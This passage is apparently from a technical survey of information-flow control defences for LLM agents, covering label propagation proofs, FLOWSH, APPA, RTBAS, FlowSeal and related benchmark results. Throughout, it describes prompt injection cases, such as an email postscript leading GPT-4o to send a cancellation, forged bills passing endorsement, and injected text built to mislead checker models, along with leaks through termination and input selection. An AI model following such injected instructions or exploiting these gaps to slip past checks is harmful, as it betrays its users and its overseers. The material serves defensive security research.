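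Reading labels can also leak information. If a secret determines whether a value gets a further label, a program that can freely inspect labels can reveal the secret. In the current version of the language, the result of a label test therefore carries the label that the value was tested against. Policies use `assert` instead, which does not change the control label but may stop the program.

### A model about which nothing is known

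The first version of the calculus, from February 2026, assumed that the model always gives the same response to the same conversation. A revision in July instead uses a function M that gives the probability M(c)(r) of response r after conversation c. The proof's only assumption about how the model chooses its responses is that the probabilities for any one conversation add up to at most 1.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the model's responses in that run. In one example, a program asks the model twice to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, then counts the heads. If the model follows the instruction exactly, the program returns two with probability 0.09, one with probability 0.42 and zero with probability 0.49.

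Two runs of an agent that differ only in the text of an untrusted email show why the proof needs no facts about M. If the conversation at a prompt has no untrusted label, it contains nothing from the email, so M receives the same conversation in both runs and gives each possible response the same probability. If the conversation has an untrusted label, the responses may differ in any way, but they also get the label, and the theorem does not cover them.

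### The theorem and runs that never finish

The theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It concerns an observer who may see only values up to some label m. For secrecy, this could be the printer, which is limited to public values, and for integrity, an imagined observer who looks only at trusted values. If two starting points differ only in parts hidden from the observer, the theorem guarantees that every result the observer can see is equally likely from both, except for differences caused by runs that never finish.

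That exception is hard to define for programs that involve chance. Suppose a program has the model flip a fair coin. If a secret is 1 and the coin shows heads, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it outputs the result of the flip.

| Secret | Heads | Tails | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The secret affects only whether the program finishes, so a definition that ignores termination should accept this program. A definition that required equal probabilities would reject it. So would one that compared only the runs that finish, because among those runs tails has probability 0.5 in the first row and 1 in the second.

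The formal definition avoids both problems. Let p₀(o) and p₁(o) be the probabilities that the program finishes with visible result o from the two starting points. There must be a third function ν such that, for every o,

p₀(o) ≤ ν(o) and p₁(o) ≤ ν(o), with Σ ν(o) ≤ 1.

A single distribution ν must give each result at least as much probability as the program gives it under either secret. For the coin program, ν can be 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If instead the program always finished but gave heads with probability 0.5 for one secret and 0.6 for the other, ν would have to be at least 0.6 for heads and 0.5 for tails. These add up to 1.1, so that program does not meet the definition.

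The proof constructs ν from a version of the program that skips all work done under labels hidden from the observer. Skipping this work cannot make any visible result less likely, because the work could affect visible results only by failing to finish and so preventing them. The two starting points differ only in their hidden parts, so they give the same probabilities once this work is skipped, and ν is defined as those probabilities. Smith and Alpízar (2011) had used the same idea, which they called stripping, in *Non-termination and secure information flow* for a simple language with random assignments. Garby and colleagues wrote their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

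### How much can leak through termination

Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the probabilities that the program gives no result from the two starting points. The gap between p₀ and ν adds up to at most δ₀, because ν adds up to at most 1 and p₀ adds up to 1 − δ₀. The gap between p₁ and ν adds up to at most δ₁ for the same reason. Therefore

½ Σ |p₀(o) − p₁(o)| ≤ (δ₀ + δ₁) / 2.

The left side is the statistical distance between the visible results, and the right side is the average probability of getting no visible result. If the program always finishes, the right side is zero and the visible results have the same probabilities. For the coin program, both sides are 0.25.

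A large δ can permit a serious leak. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023) describes a program that always returns 0 on input 0, but on input 1 returns 0 with probability 0.01 and otherwise never finishes. Both sides of the bound are 0.495. An observer who thought the two inputs equally likely and then saw the program return 0 could be 99% sure the input was 0.

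Researchers often tolerate such leaks because non-termination is an awkward way to send information. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, give the example of a function that returns 1 for even numbers and runs forever for odd ones. If the number is odd, the observer never learns whether an answer is still coming. The paper's general treatment of properties that ignore termination also covers programs with many outputs, which can leak more. If a program sends k messages, where k is a secret number, and then loops forever, an observer who has received n messages knows that k is at least n.

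The exception matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, for two reasons. First, agents fail often, and a run that a check stops counts as unfinished, as *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) notes for the same kind of check. If checks stopped 40% of runs, the bound would allow a statistical distance of 0.4, though the actual distance might be zero. Second, models write some of the code. In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov consider it reasonable to ignore termination when one can trust the code not to exploit it aggressively, but say that untrusted code calls for the stronger property. Code from a planner that has read only the user's request may deserve that trust, but code from a model that has read an attacker's email does not.

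### A missing label proves more than a present one

For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues use labels that list the sources of a value. Suppose the label on the date of the invoice payment lists the calendar but not the email. By the theorem, a different email could not have changed the probability of that date, except by keeping the run from finishing. This rules out even distributional dependence, the slightest kind of influence. The auditor can establish this without rerunning the agent or looking inside the model.

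If the label does list the email, the auditor learns much less, partly because ordinary code can add labels that don't correspond to any influence. In one of the example runs, an agent sends a meeting reminder to the author of the latest email. The planner writes the subject and body before any model has read the email, and a quarantined model then extracts the address. The email tool checks that the subject and body are trusted, and they pass. The program then uses a built-in operator to add the message to a queue, which joins all the labels in the operator's arguments. In the finished queue, all three fields are labelled untrusted, although the email could not have influenced the subject or body. An auditor should therefore read the labels at the check, before later steps join them.

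The theorem holds for every possible model M, including one that copies the email word for word and one that answers "OK" to everything. The labelling rules don't depend on which model is called, so they give both responses the same label. Leaving off the email's label would be wrong for the model that copies the email, so any proof that covers all models has to keep the label, even on a response that ignored the email. Dropping it requires evidence about the particular model or response.

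Another pair of runs illustrates this with GPT-4o and an agent that keeps everything in one conversation. The agent sent the reminder the user had requested when Bob's email was ordinary, but sent a cancellation when the email had a postscript in which Bob seemed to ask for one because of a family emergency. Both of the agent's messages had the same untrusted label, so the label could not show which one the agent had sent because of instructions in the email.

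### What the proof takes for granted

Someone has to choose the initial labels, and the theorem holds even if they choose badly. If they label the calendar as trusted but strangers can add entries by sending invitations, a stranger can set the payment date and the date will still count as trusted.

The data that tools return also needs correct labels. The February version assumes that all data is already in the program, so it doesn't cover tools that fetch new data from outside. For the banking tasks, the researchers wrote versions of the tools in the language itself. Their list of tool policies labels file contents as untrusted but includes no label for transaction descriptions, which the sender of a payment can write. Unless the code adds one elsewhere, an attacker's text in a description would count as trusted.

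The proof also assumes that a response depends only on the current conversation. A service that remembers earlier conversations would break this assumption. A quarantined model could read an email and store something from it in the service's memory, and the planner could later receive it without a label. `fork` and `clear` would not prevent this, because they affect only the conversation. A file that two agents share creates the same problem if it doesn't store labels.

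The theorem doesn't cover timing either. Hunt and colleagues note that this kind of mathematical model leaves it out entirely. An agent might send the printer the same reply whatever the balance, but take a minute longer when the balance is low because it first looks for other accounts. The labels would be correct, but the delay would still reveal information about the balance. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* (2011) reports that attacks through timing and termination work in practice.

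Finally, a program can deliberately set aside the integrity guarantee. The July revision includes an `endorse` operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Secrets stay protected, and the operation has no effect in code that already runs under an untrusted control label, so an attacker cannot simply inject it. But Randori, the agent Garby and colleagues built for the banking tasks, endorses account numbers and amounts taken from files, because its payment tool requires a trusted recipient. Garby and colleagues considered allowing endorsement only for values on a short fixed list, as FIDES does, but an account number on a new bill won't be on the list. They argue that a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file. If the bill is forged, the fraudster's account number becomes trusted and passes the check.

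## How far labels spread in simulated and working agents

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in systems of several agents to find out how much of it a designer could prevent by choosing the number of agents, the links between them and the tools each one gets.

The simulator represents a task as a set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which need the results of others. It draws these dependencies at random, about one per call, and distributes the calls among the agents, five in most experiments. It uses no language model. A chosen number of calls return sensitive data. Labels are never removed, so an agent that receives sensitive data, from a tool or from another agent, stays labeled sensitive for the rest of the task, and every tool call it makes from then on is labeled sensitive too.

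When a call needs a result that another agent holds, the data travels by the shortest route, and every agent on the route picks up the data's label. In a mesh, all agents link directly to each other, while in a star, all messages go through a central agent. Gregory and colleagues also simulated a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. For each task, they compared these with an ideal network with exactly the direct links the task needs.

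Lost utility is the share of tool calls that introduce or carry the sensitive label, and enforcement cost is the number of links someone would have to monitor. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the star network lost about 5 percentage points more utility than the ideal network, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3, while the mesh matched the ideal. Denser networks, which have a larger fraction of their possible links, tended to lose less utility (rank correlation −0.96, across only nine networks).

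Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent then held less of the data. But it increases the number of links in a mesh, from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every network. Gregory and colleagues also suggest random networks in which each possible link has a 30% chance of existing, since these have on average 70% fewer links than a mesh. But the five-agent network they drew this way happened to contain 70% of the possible links, so its good result is weak evidence about sparse networks.

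They conclude that design alone cannot stop labels from accumulating, because even the ideal network loses utility. This conclusion depends partly on how they measure utility. They count every sensitive call as lost, so if four of 20 calls are sensitive, any network loses at least 20%. They also count labelled calls as lost, though a policy might permit many of them. The measure doesn't distinguish calls that needed a sensitive result from calls that only went to an agent that had handled one earlier. The simulation doesn't run a language model, so it cannot show whether an output used the data in its prompt.

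### Five values in four calls

Suppose an agent arranges for a courier to collect a parcel. Five values each have their own label: a customer's email, the customer's account record, a stock list, a staff calendar and the courier's web page. The first model call reads two of these values, and each later call reads the previous call's output and one new value.

| Call | New values in the prompt | Output | Labels under conservative merge | Labels of visibly used values |
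|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email, account record | Order 4417 | 2 | 1 (email) |
| 2 | Stock list | Order 4417 is on shelf 12 | 3 | 2 (email, stock list) |
| 3 | Staff calendar | Collection on Tuesday at 10:00 | 4 | 1 (calendar) |
| 4 | Courier's web page | Small van booked for Tuesday at 10:00 | 5 | 2 (calendar, web page) |

The email already gives the order number, so the account record adds no new information. The calendar has only one free slot, so the third call picks that slot regardless of where the parcel is. Conservative merge attaches 14 labels, 8 of which come from values that the output doesn't visibly use. A chain of *n* such calls gets *n*(*n* + 3)/2 labels, so the total grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

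Now suppose the courier is not allowed to see either the account record or the calendar. The program blocks the booking, and either label alone would be enough to block it. A more precise tracker could remove the account record's label, which is an over-approximation. But the calendar's label is correct, because the booking reveals when a member of staff is free, so even with a perfect tracker the booking would stay blocked until someone decided that the courier may know the time. Permitting the release of a secret is called declassification, and its counterpart for untrusted data is called endorsement.

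Agents often need such permission. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the value a consequential action needs often appears only in an untrusted part of the screen. The paper's agent can endorse some values without asking a person, but only through checks that an attacker can make fail but can't use to get a value of their choice accepted. Asking a second model whether a software package is the right one would not qualify, because the package's name could contain an argument for choosing it.

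### Files opened but never read

Labels also spread through ordinary programs that an agent runs. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built *FLOWSH*, a command shell that tracks these labels. Nobody can reliably predict from a command which files it will read, so FLOWSH monitors the command as it runs. It combines the labels of every file the command opens and every server it contacts, then applies the combined label to everything the command prints or writes. If the policy forbids a change to a file, FLOWSH holds back all the command's changes until a person approves or rejects them together. It blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the computer.

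FLOWSH adds some labels unnecessarily. If a command opens a secret file for reading but never reads it, the command still gets the secret label. Each output gets the labels of all the command's inputs, whether or not they affected it. FLOWSH also ignores the order of events within a command, so a report gets the secret label even if the command wrote it before opening the secret file.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with the model GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, running each task three times. They compared it with a sandbox that permits everything, with a person approving any action it could not guarantee to be safe. They also compared it with a naive form of label tracking that treats every command's output as untrusted and secret and asks for approval before every command.

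| Tasks | Defence | Completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% |
| Office | Naive labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% |
| Office | FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | Permissive sandbox | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Naive labels | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | FLOWSH | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

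Without approvals, the permissive sandbox let all the attacks in the office tasks succeed, while FLOWSH and the naive version stopped them all.

On Terminal-Bench, the naive version and FLOWSH each completed 181 of 267 runs, but the naive version asked for approval 1,707 times in those runs and FLOWSH only 78 times. Most of the naive version's requests were therefore unnecessary, even by FLOWSH's cautious standard. The benchmark made them easy to avoid, because Kim and colleagues had labelled all its task files as trusted and public. FLOWSH had a lower completion rate than the sandbox, partly for reasons other than labels. For example, 21 runs failed because they needed a program to keep running in the background, which FLOWSH doesn't support.

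Without approvals, FLOWSH completed only 6 of 27 runs of the office tasks that needed both untrusted and secret data, but all 24 runs of the other office tasks. With approvals, it completed 21 of the 27. These results don't show whether the blocked actions used the restricted data that the tasks required. A task can need a secret file for one step and an unrelated web request for another, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a secret label doesn't mean the secret influenced a later request.

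### Counting human approvals

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measures the burden of approvals in two ways. The first, human approval load, is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes, and the second is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each. The table gives results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs.

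| Agent | Approval load | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Simple loop with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Even a single label for the whole conversation reduced approval requests by about a fifth, because the program could act without asking while the context was still trusted. Conservative merge therefore leaves an agent less autonomous than one that never asks, but it requires fewer approvals than one that always asks. Prudentia builds on FIDES and gives the planner access to the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It needed about one approval for every eleven completed tasks.

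The paper comes close to separating unused inputs from legitimately used ones by dividing tasks into data-independent and data-dependent. Posting a comment on a forum is data-independent if the user has specified what to post. If the agent reads the other comments first, it picks up their untrusted label without needing their content. Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a browser benchmark made up entirely of data-independent tasks. On AgentDojo's data-independent tasks, its completion rate without approvals was up to 25% higher than FIDES's, because it revealed hidden text to the planner less often.

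In data-dependent tasks, the agent has to act on what the untrusted text says. Prudentia reduced approvals on these tasks by a factor of up to 2.5, mainly by choosing when to ask for endorsement. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement also covers an eleventh item if an attacker has slipped one in. The experiments could not measure this risk, because they counted approvals only in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant them. Dividing tasks into two kinds also doesn't classify individual inputs, since a data-dependent task can include actions that the untrusted text did not affect.

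Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, applied similar labels to agents that use a web browser. Of their 56 ordinary tasks, 22 required moving data from one website to another, so a rule against all such transfers would block legitimate work. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task. A rival defence that requests approval only for transfers between websites averaged 0.22, but between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against it, depending on the model. Comparing approval counts is therefore fair only between systems that provide the same protection.

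### Why reading more never unblocks an action

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, proved how labels accumulate in a single conversation and designed ways to continue after a block. Their labels, like those in FIDES, consist of a set of permitted readers *R* and a trust level *t*. If a conversation starts with the label (*R*₀, *t*₀) and then takes in values with labels (*A*₁, *r*₁) to (*A*ₙ, *r*ₙ), its new label is

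(*R*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ, min(*t*₀, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)).

They call this result collapse because the whole history reduces to one set of readers and one trust level, regardless of the order of the values. The program needs to store only this one label, but the label doesn't show which value removed a reader or whether the model used that value.

The label can only become stricter, so once it is too strict for an action, reading more input cannot unblock that action. With ten possible readers and two trust levels, the label can change at most eleven times, since each change removes a reader or lowers the trust level.

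APPA therefore searches for other ways to proceed and offers them to the agent. An authorized person or program can approve that one call without changing the label. A registered routine can transform the data, for example by removing personal details, and give the result a less restrictive label. If the policy requires an earlier step, such as recording a clearance, the agent can carry out that step.

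The agent can also avoid a stricter label by reading the data in a separate branch, much like `fork` in the LLMbda calculus. The branch starts with the conversation's label, and reading the data there changes only the branch's label. If the branch returns an answer, APPA can restrict the answer's form, as FIDES and CaMeL can, but the people who set the policy must still decide whether to trust it.

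Kravchenko and colleagues tested these remedies with GPT-5.6 Luna on 20 office tasks, in 200 runs per version. The full system completed 88.0% of runs, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the offered remedies. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. With an open policy, the agent completed 90.5% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 33%. The remedies recovered nearly all the work the policy would otherwise have prevented, though the researchers had designed the tasks to exercise these mechanisms.

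The tasks include both causes of blocked work. In one, the agent must check a confidential personnel record and then send the whole company a routine message whose wording the user has supplied. The record does not affect the message, so its label on the message is spurious, and the agent can avoid the label by reading the record in a branch. In another, the agent must tell the onboarding team who a new employee's assigned "buddy" is. Only the confidential record contains that name, so the label is correct, and a routine that removes the other personal details allows the message to be sent.

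APPA keeps its labels conservative and its remedies help with both causes, so the difference between the completion rates of 88.0% and 35.0% cannot show how much of the blocked work resulted from over-approximation. Measuring that requires judging which inputs each output used. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues made such judgements on replayed agent runs, and their method removed half of the labels that came from unused inputs.

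## Permissive propagation and RTBAS: keeping only influential labels

Any method that drops the labels of unused inputs has to judge which inputs the model used, and it will sometimes be wrong. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to make those mistakes less dangerous. The system looks for a smaller set of inputs that supports the same answer, then has the model write the answer again from that set alone. The new answer gets only that set's labels.

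### Searching for a smaller set of inputs

A model receives a question and several labelled documents, and writes an answer. Testing every subset would take too long, because *n* documents have 2ⁿ subsets. Siddiqui and colleagues instead test one subset for each candidate label, made up of all the documents with that label or a less restrictive one. If the only labels are public and secret, they test only one reduced set, the public documents, however many documents there are.

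The test doesn't ask the model for a new answer. It computes how probable the original answer would be if the prompt contained only the reduced set. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. If every token has probability 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. A candidate label passes if removing the other documents raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ. With λ = 0.2, the value used in the agent experiment, a label passes if the perplexity rises from 1.25 to no more than 1.45, which corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.69.

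The search begins with the combined label of all the documents and tests the labels just below it. It continues down from each label that passes and stops at labels below which nothing passes, so it can end with several labels. For example, suppose document A gives one person's social security number and date of birth. For a second person, B gives the number, C gives the date, and D gives both. A question about both people can be answered from A, B and C or from A and D. Neither combined label is less restrictive than the other, so the application has to choose between them.

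The search therefore finds inputs that would have been enough, which may differ from the ones the model used for its original answer. In the invoice example, the email and the calendar note both gave the due date, so neither was necessary. The search can drop the email and keep the note without showing which one the model relied on.

Skipping everything below a failed label is safe only if adding documents never makes the answer less probable. Irrelevant text can distract real models and lower that probability, so the search may overlook a valid label. The search also takes much more computation when many labels cannot be ranked against each other. For example, fourteen documents with unrelated labels have 16,384 possible combinations.

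A cheaper version uses a nearest-neighbour language model, in which the main model never sees the documents. A separate component looks in them for passages that resemble the text so far and predicts the next token from what followed those passages. The system then mixes the two predictions:

p = γ · p(from the documents) + (1 − γ) · p(from the model alone)

Testing a reduced set changes only the part that comes from the documents, so the whole search needs just one extra model call.

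### How often the search found a better label

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the search with asking the model which documents had influenced its answer. They used two sizes of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. The first test had 64 questions about invented people, each with 14 separately labelled documents. The second had 40 conversations in which an agent searched the web, emails or a calendar. In 20 of those conversations, the trusted results were enough to answer, so the untrusted label could be removed. The table shows the percentage of questions in the first test that got exactly the right set of labels, and the percentage of those 20 conversations that got the better label.

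| Method | Invented people, 7B | Invented people, 70B | Agent, 7B | Agent, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 53.1% | 57.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Asking the model | 1.6% | 12.7% | 45.0% | 80.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that the search found a more permissive label than "the baseline" in more than 85% of cases. The baseline here is conservative merge, and the cases are the 20 conversations where improvement was possible. The search improved the label in 17 of them with the small model and 19 with the large one, while asking the model improved it in 9 and 16. With the large model, the search therefore improved only three more conversations than asking did. Asking worked much better with the larger model, and it may work better still with current ones, at least when there are only two labels.

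The search also relaxed labels that it should have kept, once with the small model and twice with the large one. These errors disappeared when the researchers supplied the correct answers instead of letting the model write them. The search looks only for documents that support the answer it is given, and a wrong answer may need different documents from the right one.

The search did worse on longer texts. Of 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted, 647 could have had a better label. The search found it for 57% of these with the small model and 39% with the large one. Of all the labels it relaxed, 23% with the small model and 19% with the large one left out a document that the answer needed. The results depended heavily on λ, and the best value was much higher for the news articles than for the invented people, so an operator would have to tune it for each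 kind of task.

### Why the model writes a second answer

Suppose a system ran the search and then put the more permissive label on the original answer, which the model wrote with the secret email in its prompt. The email could have affected the wording in ways that a perplexity test wouldn't detect, and if the search was wrong, the answer might even quote the email. The label would be an estimate that an attacker could try to manipulate.

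Regeneration leaves the email out of the prompt that produces the final answer. An auditor can confirm this from the program's log without knowing anything about the model. The system no longer has to establish whether the model used the email, only whether the email could reach the prompt, which ordinary code can control. The new answer still gets all the labels in its prompt, as under conservative merge, but the prompt is smaller.

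A wrong decision now makes the answer worse instead of exposing the email. If the user asks when the invoice is due, the calendar note is enough, and the second answer will probably match the first. If the user asks for the account number and the search wrongly drops the email, the model has to leave the number out or invent one. In the agent test, Siddiqui and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched reference answers. Answers from the trusted documents alone scored about the same as the originals when those documents were enough, and more than 0.3 lower when they were not.

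The system can also drop an untrusted label when a trusted source repeats what the untrusted one says. If a stranger's web page recommends a command and a university's IT administrator later confirms it, the administrator's message is enough to support the answer. The system can then regenerate the answer as trusted without anyone having to endorse the web page.

### What the choice of inputs can reveal

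Siddiqui and colleagues say regeneration guarantees that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label, even if some documents are malicious. This is true of the second model call, but the search compared all the documents to choose which ones to include in that call.

Suppose a printing firm asks an assistant when it will be paid. A public note gives 12 June, and a secret email may contain a new date. If the email agrees with the note, the search finds that the note is enough, and the program sends an answer labelled public. If the email changes the date to 1 July, the first answer is "1 July", which is improbable given only the note, so the secret label stays and the program blocks the answer. The firm can never receive text written from the email, but if it knows how the system works, it can tell whether the email changed the date by whether it gets a reply.

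The LLMbda calculus also has to prevent a label that depends on a secret from revealing it. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that labels that change during a run can open a high-bandwidth covert channel if added carelessly.

With two labels, the choice reveals at most one bit per question, though repeated questions can reveal more. With 14 unrelated labels, there are up to 2¹⁴ possible choices, so one choice can reveal up to 14 bits to someone allowed to see all the possible outcomes. Siddiqui and colleagues did not measure how much an attacker could extract in practice.

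This leak would break some guarantees but not others. Costa and colleagues mention that their framework could include regeneration. Explicit secrecy, the property they prove for FIDES, would permit the leak because the secret affects only a choice. The LLMbda calculus would not permit it, because its control label would restore the secret's label to the regenerated answer.

*All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us* (Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues) solves the problem for ordinary programs by making the program choose the label before it reads any secrets. An agent could do this by deciding in advance that the reply to the printer will be public and loading only public documents. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the search is then unnecessary. Their method is meant for answers whose destination isn't yet known, such as an email that someone may forward later, and choosing the label in advance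 is hardest in those cases.

Another solution is secure multi-execution, which runs a program once for each security level and replaces inputs above that level with dummy values. The printer would always get the answer from the public run, so secrets could not affect whether a reply arrived, but the answer might be out of date or wrong.

Dropped inputs can also affect integrity. Suppose an agent reads a contract, a later amendment that raises the price, and an attacker's email, each with its own label. The email persuades the model to give the old price. Because the contract alone supports that answer, the search may drop both the amendment and the email. The model then gives the old price again, and this answer has only the contract's label, even though the attacker's email caused the amendment to be left out. This could not happen if the only labels were "trusted" and "untrusted", because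 the search would have to keep both trusted documents. The attacker could still add confusing text to prevent the label from improving, a weakness that Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge.

### RTBAS: predicting relevance before the final call

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to every step of a tool-using agent. A screener predicts which regions of the conversation matter for the next step and joins their labels. The program then removes every region whose label isn't covered by the joined label, and the model writes its tool call from what remains. If the policy forbids a call with that joined label, the program asks the user.

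One of the two kinds of screener in RTBAS is a second language model acting as a judge. The program puts numbered markers around the regions, and the judge lists those that the next step needs. The judge does this before the agent writes the step, so the agent writes each step only once.

The other screener uses attention and needs a draft tool call, which the agent's model, GPT-4o, first writes from the full conversation. GPT-4o's internal weights aren't available, so a small open model reads the same conversation and draft. The program uses the small model's attention weights and gradients to estimate how much harder the draft would be to predict without each input token. These scores therefore describe what the small model would rely on to predict the draft, which may differ from what GPT-4o relied on. A small neural network turns the scores into a yes or no for each region. The program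 then removes the unwanted regions, and GPT-4o writes the call again. The researchers trained the network on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

Unlike the search, RTBAS never checks whether the remaining text supports the same output, so it needs less computation when there are many labels. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the search would need 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six label levels, although Siddiqui and colleagues need far fewer when the labels form a simple ranking. An agent with RTBAS still takes roughly twice as long as an unprotected one. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the average time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with attention and 9.7 with the judge.

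The program removes text by label, so if one untrusted region is relevant, every region with the same label stays in the prompt. If the agent needs the account number in the printer's email, any other email with that label stays too, including one with an injected instruction. The policy check then has to stop any call that the instruction causes. Some tasks depend on untrusted text. When a user asks an agent to find a recipe online and buy the ingredients, the shopping list comes from the web page, and RTBAS has to ask the user before anything is bought.

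### How RTBAS performed

On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It could not track one injection in the workspace tasks, because the text was labeled as the user's own writing and so was trusted. The test skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a person. Without attacks, the agent's task completion fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. Compared with an undefended agent under the same attacks, completion fell by less than 1% with the judge and 3% with the attention screener. On the Slack tasks, which often require acting on web pages, completion without attacks was only 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. The attention screener's results may overstate its performance, because its training cases came from the same benchmark.

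Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks in which an agent handles private data while shopping, booking flights or sending money. They marked by hand where the agent should ask for confirmation. The last column of the table shows how often a tool call's label listed exactly the right kinds of private data.

| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary request | Tasks with a missing request | Exactly right labels |
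|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all private data | 0 | 19 | 22.3% |
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 | 56.7% |
| RTBAS with judge | 3 | 4 | 70.0% |
| RTBAS with attention | 6 | 4 | 57.3% |

A missing confirmation request doesn't necessarily mean that data leaked. If the screener wrongly treats a credit card number as irrelevant, the program removes the number and the agent can't complete the booking. RTBAS asked for far fewer unnecessary confirmations than an agent that always asks. But the attention screener identified exactly which kinds of data a call used hardly more often than the method that treated every call as using all the private data, so an auditor could not rely on its labels as a record of what each call used.

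Zhong and colleagues say that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the text it rejects never reaches the model's final call. The same exception applies as for regeneration, because the screener reads the rejected text and its choice can depend on that text. The published pseudocode also prepares a redacted conversation for the agent's closing reply to the user, but then passes the model the full one. This is probably a slip, but a developer who copied it would lose the protection for those replies.

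### FlowSeal: checking the finished text

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which protects a person's private records from outsiders who talk to that person's agent. FlowSeal, by contrast, tracks labels conservatively, so once the agent has read a protected record, everything it writes counts as derived from that record. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to send or share something. If the recipient isn't known to be trusted, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation that led to it. It must answer SAFE if nothing in the text could have come from the records, and BLOCKED otherwise.

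This check tests for visible use. If the checker answers SAFE, FlowSeal releases the original text, which the agent wrote with the private records in its prompt. Its theorem is that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The code guarantees that the check runs, but a model judges whether the text is harmless.

Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with fixed answers to measure its contribution. The attack in this test disguises a request for private information as ordinary work on a shared document.

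| Checker | Private items leaked under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Compares the text with the records | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The top row shows conservative merge without exceptions, because nobody in the test approved requests. The researchers wrote ordinary tasks that didn't need private records, so all the work lost in that row was due to over-approximation. The checker recovered most of that work. The small difference in leaks between the top two rows is probably noise, since blocking everything shouldn't leak more than blocking selectively.

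Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items. Its main weakness is that the checker can miss a private fact when the agent rewords it or puts it inside a longer sentence. The checker can also block a harmless message that mentions a record by name. It checks each message separately, so it may miss a fact that becomes clear only from several messages. When the owner was willing to approve the release of a record, FlowSeal shared it in only 32.7% of runs, compared with 61.4% to 87.1% for four other defences. This was mainly because the agent asked for approval less often.

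The tests excluded prompt injection. An injected instruction could make the agent write text designed to mislead the checker, and hiding the conversation from the checker would not prevent this, because the checker has to read that text. If this works, the private fact itself leaks. By contrast, when the search or RTBAS wrongly drops a label, the final text comes from a prompt without the secret, so an outsider can learn only what the choice of inputs reveals.

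## PRISM: judging use from the prompt and the output

FlowSeal's checker compares a message with private records while the agent is running. A developer reviewing an application's source code has no message to compare yet, but still needs to know whether an input could pass through a model call and reach a dangerous operation. PRISM, a method from 2026, helps answer this by running each prompt once with plausible values and inferring from the prompt and the output which inputs the model used.

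### Tools that stop at the call or start after it

A static taint tool can treat the prompt as a sink. CodeQL already had an experimental prompt injection check for Python when GitHub (2026) added one for JavaScript and TypeScript in version 2.26.0. The new check reports values from users that flow into a model's system prompt. It follows data only as far as the prompt, so a developer can't learn from the warning whether the program shows the model's answer to a person or runs it as code.

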